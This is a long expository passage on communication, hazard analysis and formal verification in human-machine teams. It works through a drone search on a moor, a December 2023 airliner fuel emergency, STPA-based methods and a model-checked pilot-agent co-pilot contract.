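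People leave much unsaid because other people can work it out. Barnes and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to "put a glass of water down". A person would look for a table rather than drop the glass or leave it on the floor. For each such constraint, a designer must decide whether the operator will state it, the machine will assume it or the machine will ask. Barnes and colleagues note that a small, specialised vocabulary may be more efficient for simple commands. It is also easier to test, since a verifier can check every permitted message, but it may fail in situations its designers did not anticipate.

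A machine that asks questions also needs information about whether anyone is available to answer them. Otherwise, a machine working in a team may stop to wait for an operator who is busy with something else. Availability hardly matters in one-way automation, because the machine acts on a command whenever one arrives.

An override should specify how long it applies. Barnes and colleagues imagine a machine planner that sends a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as watching the bridge becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the planner to give more weight to timeliness and then assess its revised plan, or suggest sending a drone and leave the planner to work out the implications. The change of weight could affect every later plan, whereas the suggestion concerns only this bridge. If the planner confuses the two, it may keep favouring speed on tasks where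 the operator would prefer care.

### Who starts, and who has to answer

Barnes and colleagues write that each member of a team must know when to volunteer information and when to ask for it. Holder and colleagues consider machines less able than people to notice when somebody needs information but has not asked for it. Designers can reduce this difficulty by deciding in advance which events the machine must report. These should include events that the recipient has no reason to ask about, such as a fault or an unexpected find. The recipient can request the rest, including most explanations. Whoever hands over control must tell the recipient early enough for them to prepare, and include any background they need.

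Sending a message does not ensure that it has any effect. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives an example in which Don emails Michael an invitation to meet at a restaurant. Don then waits for evidence that Michael has received it, understood it and committed to it, and may telephone if no reply comes. An automatic receipt from a radio link shows only that the message arrived. If the recipient repeats the content, the sender can check that the recipient has it right, and an explicit "will do" adds a commitment to act.

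Levesque and colleagues interpret words such as "OK" and "uh-huh" as attempts to establish the mutual beliefs that joint work requires. In *Confirmations and Joint Action*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) use the same theory to explain why people confirm things so often when they talk each other through a task. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, a study of natural problem-solving conversations, found, however, that listeners often do not indicate whether they accept what they have heard, so the speaker has to infer it from what the listener says next. Relying on such inference is risky in a safety-critical system, where silence could mean agreement, distraction or a broken link.

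However many acknowledgements are exchanged, some doubt remains because the last one may not have arrived. According to *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), people in conversation try to establish that the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes". Designers can apply the same standard. An order to stay out of an area should be repeated in full and confirmed, while a position report that another will replace in two seconds needs no answer.

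### A search worked through

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is searching a moor for a missing walker. It chooses its own route, and its software flags warm spots in the infrared picture. The operator decides which spots are people, directs a rescue party by radio and keeps track of other air traffic. In the one-way version, the aircraft would fly a preset path and send back video, and the operator would search the video unaided. The numbers that follow are invented.

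Each deadline depends on how long the recipient needs to act. Say a rescue helicopter will enter the northern part of the moor in 180 seconds, and the aircraft may take 100 seconds to get clear. That leaves 80 seconds. If the operator needs 30 seconds to mark the closed area and 20 to check the copy the aircraft sends back, 30 seconds remain for transmission. A limit of 10 seconds per attempt therefore allows three attempts.

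Asterisks mark the messages that the one-way version would not need.

| Sender and message | Content | Trigger | Deadline | Expected response | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator: search order | Search area and closed airspace | Start of search, or any change | Copy returns within 10 s | Aircraft sends back the boundaries it has stored; operator confirms | Stored boundaries match the order in every trial, and the aircraft leaves newly closed airspace within 100 s of confirmation |
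| 2. Aircraft: status | Position, mode, battery, areas covered | Every 2 s | On display within 1 s | None | The display marks every report older than 5 s as out of date |
| 3. Aircraft: change of plan* | New route, reason, expected finishing time | Aircraft finds a better order for the remaining areas | 15 s before it turns | None required; operator may veto | Every such change in the log comes at least 15 s after its message, and every veto in that time prevents the change |
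| 4. Aircraft: possible find* | Image, location, confidence | Software flags a warm spot | 5 s | Operator answers "person", "not a person" or "look again" within 60 s; otherwise aircraft lists the spot as unresolved and moves on | Every flag in the log has a matching message within 5 s, and every unanswered one stays on the list |
| 5. Aircraft: limit warning* | Areas where fog makes detection unreliable | Visibility falls below the tested range | Before it reports the area as covered | Operator chooses to skip the area, revisit it or send the rescue party | In simulated fog, the aircraft never reports an affected area as covered without a warning |
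| 6. Operator: availability* | "Busy" or "free", and for how long | Operator turns to another task or returns | 5 s | Aircraft displays the entry and holds back questions that can wait | The display matches the operator's last entry, and every held question appears once the operator is free |
| 7. Either: end of search* | "Found", "impossible" or "called off", with the reason | Either partner learns of it | 10 s | The other confirms; the sender repeats the message until it does | Both logs show the same ending within 30 s, for each ending that testers introduce |
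| 8. Operator: recall | "Return now" | Operator's decision | 2 s | Aircraft turns back and reports its new mode | The aircraft complies within 2 s from every mode, including while it waits for an answer |

The one-way aircraft would still need boundaries, status reports and a recall command. It would not need information about why the search had ended, since it has no goal of its own to drop, or about whether the operator was busy, since it sends the operator no questions. It could fly through fog without warning the operator, because it does not report areas as searched and the operator would see the fog in the video.

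Writing the messages side by side also reveals conflicts. If the aircraft makes a possible find while the operator is busy, message 4 requires an answer within a minute, but message 6 tells the aircraft to hold back questions that can wait. The designer must decide whether a possible find can wait, and in a search for a missing person it presumably can't. Message 5 has a different weakness. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when a system nears the edge of its operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to work in, but note that this edge may be hard to detect. If the aircraft can't measure visibility, the operator will have to report the fog to it.

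The tests in the table cover the delivery of reports and the response to them. Other kinds of test are needed to establish that the reports are true and lead to better decisions.

### The case for sharing less

Every message in the table takes some of the operator's attention. Suppose the aircraft flags 24 warm spots during a 40-minute search, most of them sheep or sun-warmed rocks, and the operator spends 20 seconds on each. That takes eight minutes, or a fifth of the search. If engineers make the detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer people, and the number of flags rises to 72, the operator will spend 24 of the 40 minutes looking at pictures. An operator who is also directing a rescue party may not have that much time. Setting the detector's sensitivity is therefore partly a decision about how much the aircraft should tell the operator.

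Chen, Procci and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information on a display, although a machine can offset some of this by doing calculations for the operator. More detail does not always help, even when there is time to read it. In one experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, telling operators how old a report was undid the benefit of giving them a reason for a change of route. An unwanted message can also put people off the machine altogether. In the Air University article *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons says the cartoon paper clip that used to pop up on computer screens annoyed most people because it had "zero shared intent with its users" and got in their way.

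*The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* argues that what partners should say or leave out depends on their limited attention and powers of inference, how closely their beliefs must agree, and how much error the task tolerates. On the moor, the operator and the aircraft must agree exactly about closed airspace, but it does little harm if they differ slightly on the order in which the aircraft will search the remaining areas.

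Cutting messages is also risky, as the convoy shows, because a partner who hears nothing has to guess why. The status report in the table reduces that risk without interrupting anyone. If it is recent and shows no change, the operator knows that the link is working and the search is continuing. Designers can reserve sounds and pop-up windows for messages that require action before the operator would next look at the display, such as a possible find or the end of the search. A change of route could appear only on the map, unless it takes the aircraft away from an area that the rescue party is waiting to hear about. The operator would sometimes miss the 15-second window to veto a change, but could still order the aircraft back afterwards.

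## Finding the ways the team can fail

A table of messages like the one for the moor sets out what should happen. To find out what could go wrong, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. The older methods look for failed parts. With a fault tree, an analyst works back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. With a failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst takes each component in turn and works out what would happen if it failed. Both methods suit a battery or a radio link. But Leveson points out in *STPA Handbook* that components can also interact unsafely when none has failed.

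The fuel emergency of December 2023, which inspired the runway-scheduling example, was close to such a case. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes it in *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025). An airliner with 301 people on board was waiting to land at Manchester in strong winds when its crew asked to divert to East Midlands. A controller there replied that the airport couldn't take an aircraft of that size. The reply was wrong because air traffic control had asked the wrong department. Nine minutes later the controller tried to correct it but got no answer, and the aircraft went to Birmingham.

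There, a warning of sudden wind changes made the crew abandon their landing, and they declared a fuel emergency. One controller told them to expect another 25 nautical miles of flying and passed them to a colleague, who knew about the emergency but lined up another aircraft first because it was already on his frequency. When that aircraft overshot its turn towards the runway, he could have brought the airliner in ahead of it, but he was under a heavy workload and missed the chance. The airliner flew 53 nautical miles and landed with 1,250 kg of fuel, below its final reserve of 1,911 kg.

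No equipment had broken. East Midlands sent a false report and corrected it too late. At Birmingham the emergency message was true, prompt and understood, but the airliner still landed second. A hazard analysis of a team has to cover both kinds of failure.

### Questions to ask wherever information crosses

Larwood and colleagues look for such failures where information passes between person and machine. The analyst draws the two partners' observe-orient-decide-act loops side by side and marks every arrow between them. For each arrow that carries machine output to the person, the analyst works through six questions about the machine. The failures in the last column are invented examples.

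| Property | Question | Possible failure of the runway aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | It often leaves too small a gap between landings |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | The gaps are too small mainly behind large aircraft |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | Identical traffic produces a different landing order on a second run |
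| Stability | Can a small change in the input greatly change the output? | A slight change in one aircraft's speed reshuffles the whole queue |
| Uncertainty | Does the machine allow for doubtful inputs and report its own confidence? | It treats a pilot's rough fuel estimate as exact |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gently near the edge of the design conditions? | It produces unusable sequences when a storm diverts many aircraft at once |

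The analyst also considers whether the person will use the output as the designer intended, and classes the possible behaviour as use, misuse, abuse or disuse. A controller who entered a false emergency to move a favoured flight up the queue would be abusing the aid.

In the worked example, Larwood and colleagues follow the arrow along which the aid recommends a landing sequence and the controller observes it. One general failure is that the controller cannot understand the output in time, which they divide into a recommendation that makes no sense and one that makes sense but takes too long to work out. A separate failure is a recommendation that keeps changing.

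The next step is to trace effects and causes along the diagram. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller has 40 seconds to choose a plan, needs 30 to make their own and needs 25 to understand the aid's. The controller doesn't have time for both, so they have to decide whether to rely on the aid before knowing what it recommends. If this happens often, it may lead to the disuse or misuse described earlier. Working backwards, Larwood and colleagues find two possible causes: data near the edge of the conditions the aid was designed for, and a sequence that changes when the input changes slightly.

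These causes need different remedies. For unstable output, an engineer can add hysteresis, so that the output changes only after the input has moved by a set margin. For example, the aid might replace its recommendation only if the new sequence saves at least a minute of total delay. The display would be steadier, but the controller would sometimes see a plan with slightly more delay than the best one, though the difference would be less than a minute. For data near the edge, Larwood and colleagues suggest designing the aid for a wider range of conditions than it should meet in service. They also suggest monitoring how often operators accept its advice, since an unusual pattern could reveal misuse or disuse.

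Bad weather can push the aid towards its limits when the controller has the least attention to spare, as the diversions to Birmingham illustrate. An analysis of the aid alone could miss this problem, because every recommendation might be correct.

The method has gaps, some of which Larwood and colleagues acknowledge. None of the six questions covers whether a person can understand the output in time, so an analyst who used only those questions could miss the very failure that Larwood and colleagues trace. They say the questions are not exhaustive and suggest adding others, for example about timing. Their example also follows information only from the machine to the person. If a controller carried out their own plan without entering it, the aid would keep making recommendations for a queue that no longer existed. The analyst also considers only one failure at a time. *Toward Resilient Human-AI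 Collaboration* (2026) argues that failures in human-AI teams rarely occur alone and can trigger one another, though it supports this with a conceptual model rather than counts of incidents.

### When two safe actions are unsafe together

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines commands instead of messages. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst looks for situations in which it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst explains how each dangerous case could arise. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists timing mismatches and wrong assumptions between parts of a system among the causes analysts look for.

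*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example in which a person works with a machine that plans for a fleet of drones. The machine updates its plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it, and the operator ends up approving a plan after it has stopped serving the mission. This is almost the same failure as the runway aid's changing sequence, except that the analysis starts from the operator's late command instead of the machine's unstable message.

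Ordinary STPA examines one controller's commands at a time, which can hide a danger. Suppose the search aircraft on the moor and a rescue helicopter are converging at the same height. The aircraft can climb on its own, and the operator can tell the helicopter to climb.

| | Aircraft climbs | Aircraft stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator tells the helicopter to climb** | Same height: danger | Safe |
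| **Operator gives no instruction** | Safe | Same height: danger |

The upper left cell shows how the aircraft and the helicopter could collide if both climb. An analyst who looked only at the aircraft, and assumed that the helicopter would hold its height, would miss this and conclude that climbing is always safe. An analyst who looked only at the operator would conclude the same about telling the helicopter to climb. One remedy is for the partners to exchange their intended manoeuvres before acting and choose different ones.

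STPA-Teaming, an extension that Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, completed in 2024, makes the search for such combinations systematic. It covers four problems of authority:

- **Gaps:** neither partner acts, as in the lower right cell.
- **Overlaps:** both act, as in the upper left cell.
- **Transfers:** control passes from one partner to the other too early, too late or incompletely. The operator might release manual control before the aircraft is ready to take over.
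- **Mismatches:** authority and responsibility do not fit together. The operator might be responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart but unable to stop one of them from climbing.

The number of combinations makes this analysis difficult. If one controller has six commands and each can be unsafe in four ways, the analyst has 6 × 4 = 24 items to consider. Two such controllers give 24 × 24 = 576 pairs, and three give 13,824 triples. Most will turn out to be harmless, but the analyst still has to check them. Pairs also miss cases where one controller gives several commands at once. If each of two controllers can give or withhold each of its six commands, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns, before considering timing.

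Kopeikin's algorithm keeps this manageable by grouping similar combinations, discarding groups that don't matter and examining the rest in more detail. For example, if four people and the aircraft's software can each order the aircraft home, there are 32 combinations of who does and does not give the order. An analyst can start with two groups, one in which nobody gives the order and one in which somebody does. If only the first group is dangerous, the analyst doesn't need to examine the other 31 combinations separately.

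But the grouping has to suit the hazard. If the analyst sorted the climbing example into "nobody climbs" and "somebody climbs", the second group would mix two safe combinations with one that ends in a collision. Neogi and colleagues likewise note that a more detailed analysis can expose unsafe combinations that a coarser one would hide.

### Nine things that make a team more than two controllers

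After finding a dangerous combination, the analyst next explains why the partners might produce it. Kopeikin and colleagues identify nine dynamics of collaborative control, or ways in which controllers can work together, that an analyst can use as a checklist of causes. The failures in the table are invented examples from the moor.

| Dynamic | What it involves | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
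| Cognitive alignment | Partners have compatible pictures of the situation | The operator thinks an area is finished; the aircraft has postponed it |
| Lateral coordination | Partners arrange their actions with each other | Aircraft and helicopter both climb |
| Mutually closing control loops | Partners help each other complete the cycle of action and feedback | The aircraft flags a warm spot, but nobody reports whether it was the walker |
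| Shared authority | More than one partner may control the same thing | Operator and aircraft change the route at the same moment |
| Transfer of authority | Control passes from one partner to another | Each believes the other is steering |
| Dynamic authority | What a partner may do changes during the task | The aircraft keeps choosing its route after the operator has withdrawn permission |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes | A police coordinator takes command, but the aircraft still follows the operator |
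| Dynamic membership | Partners join or leave | A second aircraft arrives without knowing which areas are finished |
| Dynamic connectivity | Who can reach whom changes | A ridge blocks the radio link during a change of plan |

One-way automation has fewer of these ways to fail. For example, a preset search aircraft has no plan of its own to postpone, though its operator could still lose contact with it.

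Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature to find out whether designers build systems with the nine dynamics. The examples included formation flying by human pilots, drone light shows and planned teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. They found all nine, and interactions in systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than interactions in systems already in use. The researchers came across most of the systems while reading about teaming, so the sample cannot show how common each dynamic is in aviation. It does support the narrower claim that designers are planning arrangements that existing safety analyses were not built to handle.

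Kopeikin then applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the system had missed. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop used the method on aircraft that must keep laser beams pointed at each other to communicate. She found that poor coordination could break the link, as could failures of individual components. The method still depends on the analyst's skill, because finding the causes of a dangerous combination involves rules of thumb.

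### Coordination on a drone course in Norway

STPA-Coordination is a related but older method, which Kip Johnson introduced in 2017 in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*. It gives guidance on four kinds of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. These elements overlap with the nine dynamics, but an analyst can use them to look for what is missing when partners depend on each other, whereas the dynamics describe how control is arranged. *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that coordination is not the same as communication. At Birmingham, for example, the controller had the message but did not rearrange the traffic.

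Johnson tried the method on plans to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside other military and civil traffic, and found dangerous situations that were not in the official hazard analysis. In both his comparison and Kopeikin's, the person who developed the new method also applied it, to a system that others had already analysed. Some of the extra findings may therefore come from a motivated expert taking a second look rather than from the method. A fairer test would give two groups of analysts the same system and the same number of hours, with only one group using the new method.

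*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA-Coordination to people learning to operate drone swarms on a five-day certification course at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Trainees spent a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days flying. They controlled up to three drones and alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks, and vehicle operator, who handled matters such as launches and batteries. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages and observers' notes, and analysed two flying sessions from 1 February 2024. High winds interrupted one session, and the other took place under low cloud with poor visibility.

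Three problems stood out. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, especially when they were swapping roles, which delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful, but when several drones were flying, there were sometimes so many alerts that trainees missed important ones. Trainees were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue a task after an interruption. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link failed or a battery ran low, so operators could be unsure what a drone would do next even when it was behaving as designed.

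Two operators can confuse orders with suggestions, and the drone may then wait for a command that each expects the other to give. An analysis that assumed a single controller would probably miss this problem. Stensrud and colleagues propose showing on the display who has authority over each task, filtering alerts by importance and rehearsing role changes.

The study by Stensrud and colleagues is better evidence that the method can organise problems than that it can predict them, because observers had already noticed coordination trouble on the course, which prompted the analysis. They also say the resulting changes improved training, but they give no before-and-after measurements.

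### Will anyone notice the fault?

Analysts often respond to a hazard by adding a check, such as having the operator monitor the battery or the machine monitor the operator, but that check can also fail. Researchers at Penn State studied this problem with a computer simulation of a drone delivery service, which Neogi and colleagues describe. In one simulated day, five electric drones flew 30 missions, comprising 60 flights. One drone had a degraded battery. If nobody noticed, it would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

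The researchers varied who did which job, who had which information and when monitoring took place, and compared basic, full and extended forms of monitoring. The simulation could add monitoring work wherever authority and responsibility were mismatched. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly without false alarms. Accuracy depended heavily on how information was spread across the team and when the check took place. More monitoring meant more work for the agents and more information to send.

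A check can prevent the accident only if it happens before take-off. Busy agents put off monitoring until it was too late. Delaying a delivery has immediate consequences, but a missed check usually goes unnoticed while everything is working. Neogi and colleagues point out that airline crews guard against this by making cross-checks an explicit duty, and suggest that new kinds of operation may need something similar.

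False alarms cause problems too. Suppose each drone flies 12 times a day, and a check before every flight wrongly reports a healthy battery as faulty 5 per cent of the time. The four healthy drones make 48 flights a day, so the team can expect two or three false alarms. An operator who gets used to dismissing them may also dismiss the warning about the real fault.

The agents in the simulation were computer models, so the results show how workload and information can limit monitoring, not how often real people would miss the battery. Researchers disagree somewhat about how well people monitor. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), Pritchett, who led the Penn State research, told a conference that "human operators are poor monitors", and cited a report from 1951. Neogi and colleagues read what appears to be the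 same report more narrowly, as showing that people are poor at passive monitoring and may do better with improved tools or tasks.

The narrower reading is more useful to a verifier. "The operator will monitor the battery" is a weak safeguard if the operator has nothing to do but watch a number. It is stronger if the operator must compare the charge with the energy needed for the next flight and record the result before releasing the drone. Pritchett prefers machines that detect when they are reaching their limits and request help. That would relieve the operator of constant watching, but only for problems the machine can detect.

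### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on how the partners affect each other. For a machine that only gives advice, such as the runway aid, the questions of Larwood and colleagues are a sensible starting point because most of the risk lies in how the controller interprets the output. If person and machine can both act on the same thing, or control can pass between them, the analyst also needs to use STPA-Teaming to search for unsafe combinations of actions. STPA-Coordination suits groups in which several people and machines have changing roles, as on the Norwegian course. A simulation is worth the effort when a safeguard depends on someone noticing something in time. Fault trees and failure modes analysis remain useful for physical parts with known failure rates.

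A project may need more than one of these methods. Adriaensen (2022) tried three system-wide approaches, including the one behind STPA, on a robot that works alongside people, and found that each added something to conventional risk assessment. The time each method takes limits how many a project can use. In *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy*, Pennington (2024) applied STPA-Coordination to a fighter pilot with an AI wingman. She found 290 loss scenarios and causes and derived 83 points from them for designers to consider. Pennington and colleagues report 54 hours of modelling for the wingman case. That is modest for a combat aircraft but a lot for a small company's delivery drone.

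This analysis is most valuable before the division of labour is final. In *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach*, Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) first used STPA to work out which control responsibilities an aircraft needs, then compared ways of dividing them between pilot and automation. On the moor, an early analysis might lead designers to give only one partner the authority to keep the aircraft and helicopter apart. Once the software is finished, adding a warning to the manual would be cheaper than changing who has that authority.

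### What a list of hazards cannot tell a verifier

None of these analyses of interactions produces a probability. Pennington's 290 entries do not show whether a given scenario will occur once a week or once in the life of the fleet. Engineers can estimate how often a battery will fail from records of similar batteries, but they have no comparable records for estimating how often a controller will misunderstand a new aid during a storm. An analyst can still rank scenarios by the severity of the harm, leaving the frequencies to be estimated from tests with people and experience in use.

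An analyst also cannot show that the list is complete. Analysts using STPA found interactions that component-based methods tend to miss, and those using its extensions then found more. One rough check is to have two analysts work separately. If one finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30 and 20 appear on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, which suggests that about ten are missing. The estimate assumes that a scenario missed by one analyst is no more likely to be missed by the other. If they tend to miss the same scenarios, as people with the same training often do, the true total is higher.

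Past incidents provide another check. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) bases its classification of failures between people and AI agents on incidents, and contrasts this with a list of failures that Microsoft's security testers anticipated rather than observed. A verifier can combine the two approaches by checking whether the analysts' list covers incidents they have not studied. For the runway aid, the list should include a case in which the controller knows about an emergency and still lets another aircraft land first.

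An omission at this stage carries over into later work, including formal proofs that the team meets its safety requirements. Researchers at Iowa State, whose work Neogi and colleagues summarise, found that automated safety analysis of a design model cannot be trusted if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario. They traced such omissions to wrongly defined safety constraints, badly constrained models of the controlled process and inadequately designed controllers. If the model of the moor contains no fog, a proof that the aircraft never reports an unsearched area as covered does not apply to foggy days.

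## Proving properties of the team with formal models

A hazard analysis lists things that must not happen. To prove that they cannot, an engineer can describe the system in mathematical rules and apply model checking to this formal model. By the late 1990s researchers were using this method on one-way automation to look for mode confusion, in which an operator believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another.

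In one such case, a captain in a flight simulator set an airliner's autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched itself to a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the instruction to stop. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off too, and the aircraft flew on through its assigned altitude. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) wrote one set of rules for the autopilot and another for what a pilot would plausibly believe, which was that a limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it. A program compared the two over every possible sequence of events and found the one that had surprised the captain in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tried a repair that other researchers had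 proposed. The program found a new mismatch, and another after he fixed that one.

The final design had seven states and no mismatches. Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. The design still produced no surprises if a light showed whether the limit was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. Rushby cites Degani and Heymann, who had described an autopilot in service with a less helpful display, which left pilots unable to predict what some of their actions would do.

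Rushby had to model only the pilot's beliefs, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. But in a team, the machine acts on the person's answers, so the model must also include some account of how the person answers.

### Turning requirements into formulas

A requirement has to be written precisely before anyone can prove it. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, did this for a robot that helps people dress. They used FRET, a NASA tool that converts restricted English into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. They began with 146 requirements derived from a hazard analysis and ended with 117. They had to split some, and found that others specified the same behaviour even though they came from different hazards.

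Several of these requirements concern what the robot tells the user. If the user asks for a garment they are already wearing, the robot must say so immediately. When it starts looking for a garment, it must tell the user and remind them not to move the garment.

Vague words in the requirements had to be replaced with numbers, which came from an expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. "Timely" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement and "within five ticks" of the model's clock in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions with the user became a probability of at least 0.9. A robot that missed one possible collision in ten would satisfy this last requirement, but proving that it did so would not show whether that miss rate is acceptable, which is a matter for validation. The whole exercise took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion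 with the expert.

### Two contracts and a theorem

The co-pilot for urban air transport described earlier is the most complete example of such a proof for a team. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the aircraft three position sensors: satellite navigation (GPS), a laser scanner and an inertial unit, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements. Tall buildings can disturb GPS. The software agent acting as co-pilot compares the three positions and rates a sensor reliable if it agrees closely enough with at least one of the others. If the sensor in use becomes unreliable, the agent alerts the pilot and recommends another. The pilot makes the final decision to accept or reject the recommendation.

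The researchers wrote an assume-guarantee contract for each partner. Such a contract states what a component promises, provided that its surroundings behave as assumed. In simplified form, the contracts for the sensor alerts are:

- **Pilot:** if the agent reported a sensor unreliable at the previous step, answer "agree" or "disagree" now. Otherwise give no answer.
- **Agent:** keep using the same sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and a reliable replacement was available at the previous step. In that case, switch to the recommended sensor.

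They then listed nine properties that the team should have. One is that an unreliable sensor stays in use only for a good reason: the pilot disagreed with the agent's assessment, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or there was no reliable sensor to switch to. For sensor 1, the formula is:

(active = 1 ∧ ¬reliable₁) → (answer₁ = disagree ∨ prev(reliable₁) ∨ ¬prev(available))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", the arrow means "implies", and "prev" refers to the previous step. "Available" means that at least one sensor was reliable.

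The AGREE tool proved from the contracts that the team has this property. The argument is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose the property failed. Then sensor 1 is in use and unreliable, it was also unreliable one step earlier when a reliable sensor was available, and the pilot did not disagree. The pilot's contract requires an answer, so the pilot must have agreed. If sensor 1 was already in use at the previous step, the agent's contract required it to switch to the recommended sensor, so sensor 1 can't still be in use. If another sensor was in use, the agent must have just switched to sensor 1, which means it recommended a sensor it rated unreliable. Its requirements forbid this. Both cases are impossible, so the property holds.

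The analysis stays small because the proof uses only the contracts and does not depend on how the agent's software works or what the pilot is thinking. Both partners' behaviour is also fixed in advance, so the analysis does not have to search for a successful strategy, which is an undecidable problem.

The result is limited, however, because the property still holds if the pilot wrongly disagrees and keeps a faulty sensor in use. It also holds if two sensors drift in the same direction. They would then agree with each other, and the agent would report the one correct sensor as unreliable.

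### Checking the agent's code

The theorem applies to a real co-pilot only if the software satisfies the agent's contract. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote the agent as a set of if-then rules in Soar, a programming system modelled on human reasoning. They built a translator to convert those rules into the input language of the model checker nuXmv. They then ran 24 queries about the unreliable sensor and 26 about a scenario in which a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, the pilot abandons the landing and the agent proposes other sites.

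The model checker also needed facts about the aircraft. Without them, it found impossible failures, such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle. The researchers added the relationship between throttle and altitude, along with other data from a flight simulator.

Verification and simulation together brought nine errors to light.

| Where the error lay | What was wrong |
|---|---|
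| Agent's design | It did not process the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", which a separate program was handling |
| Agent's design | It ignored the pilot's choice after an aborted landing |
| Agent's design | It recommended a replacement sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable |
| Agent's design | It did not cancel the command to abort a landing after dealing with it |
| Agent's design | A gap in a rule let the throttle exceed its maximum |
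| Agent's requirements | Misplaced brackets affected the choice of recommended sensor |
| Pilot's assumed behaviour | The pilot chose a landing option one step too late |
| Translation | The translator included an internal Soar variable that it should have left out |
| Translation | The translator treated some decimal numbers as whole numbers |

The first three errors concern the information that makes the pilot and agent a team. An agent that ignores the pilot's answer might still fly well in a test where the pilot always accepts its advice. Failing to check the recommendation is just as serious, because the proof above depends on that check.

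The two translation errors were in the verification tools, not the co-pilot. One of them let properties pass that should have failed. A verifier can guard against this by including a few queries known to be false. If the model checker "proves" those, its other results cannot be trusted.

There is also a gap between the theorem and the code, because the researchers developed the agent in parallel with the contracts and the two did not match exactly. For example, the agent had no concept of a "recommended sensor", so they translated the intent of each requirement into the nearest equivalent. They proved that the agent never changes sensor until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. This rules out unauthorised changes, but the theorem also requires that the agent does change sensor once the pilot has agreed, which takes a separate query. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend building future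 software from the contracts and keeping the two consistent.

### When the pilot does not answer

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that nobody can impose a requirement on a person as they would on a component. The pilot's contract is therefore a prediction of what the pilot will do, and the theorem holds only when that prediction is right. Suppose a pilot answers 97 per cent of alerts. The theorem does not cover the other 3 per cent. If each flight has five alerts and misses are independent, the pilot will miss at least one alert on about 14 per cent of flights.

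The theorem implies only that those six alerts might end badly. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses a later version of the model to examine what could happen when the pilot fails to answer. Two requirements failed. One was that the pilot answers. The other was the property proved above, for which the tool produced a two-step counterexample. At the first step, the sensor in use is unreliable, a reliable one is available and the pilot gives no answer. At the second, the pilot still hasn't answered and the aircraft is still using the unreliable sensor, even though the agent and all the sensors have behaved as specified.

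Their new agent switches sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds. As they describe it, the agent does this only when the error is in the most serious range, where it always raises an alert. The errors in the counterexample were in two milder ranges, so the rule apparently would not resolve that case.

Automatic switching also changes the contract, because the original agent could change sensors only with the pilot's agreement, whereas the new one can switch if the pilot doesn't respond. A pilot who takes six seconds to compare the map with the view outside may find that the agent has already switched. Engineers therefore have to rewrite the contract and prove the team's properties again.

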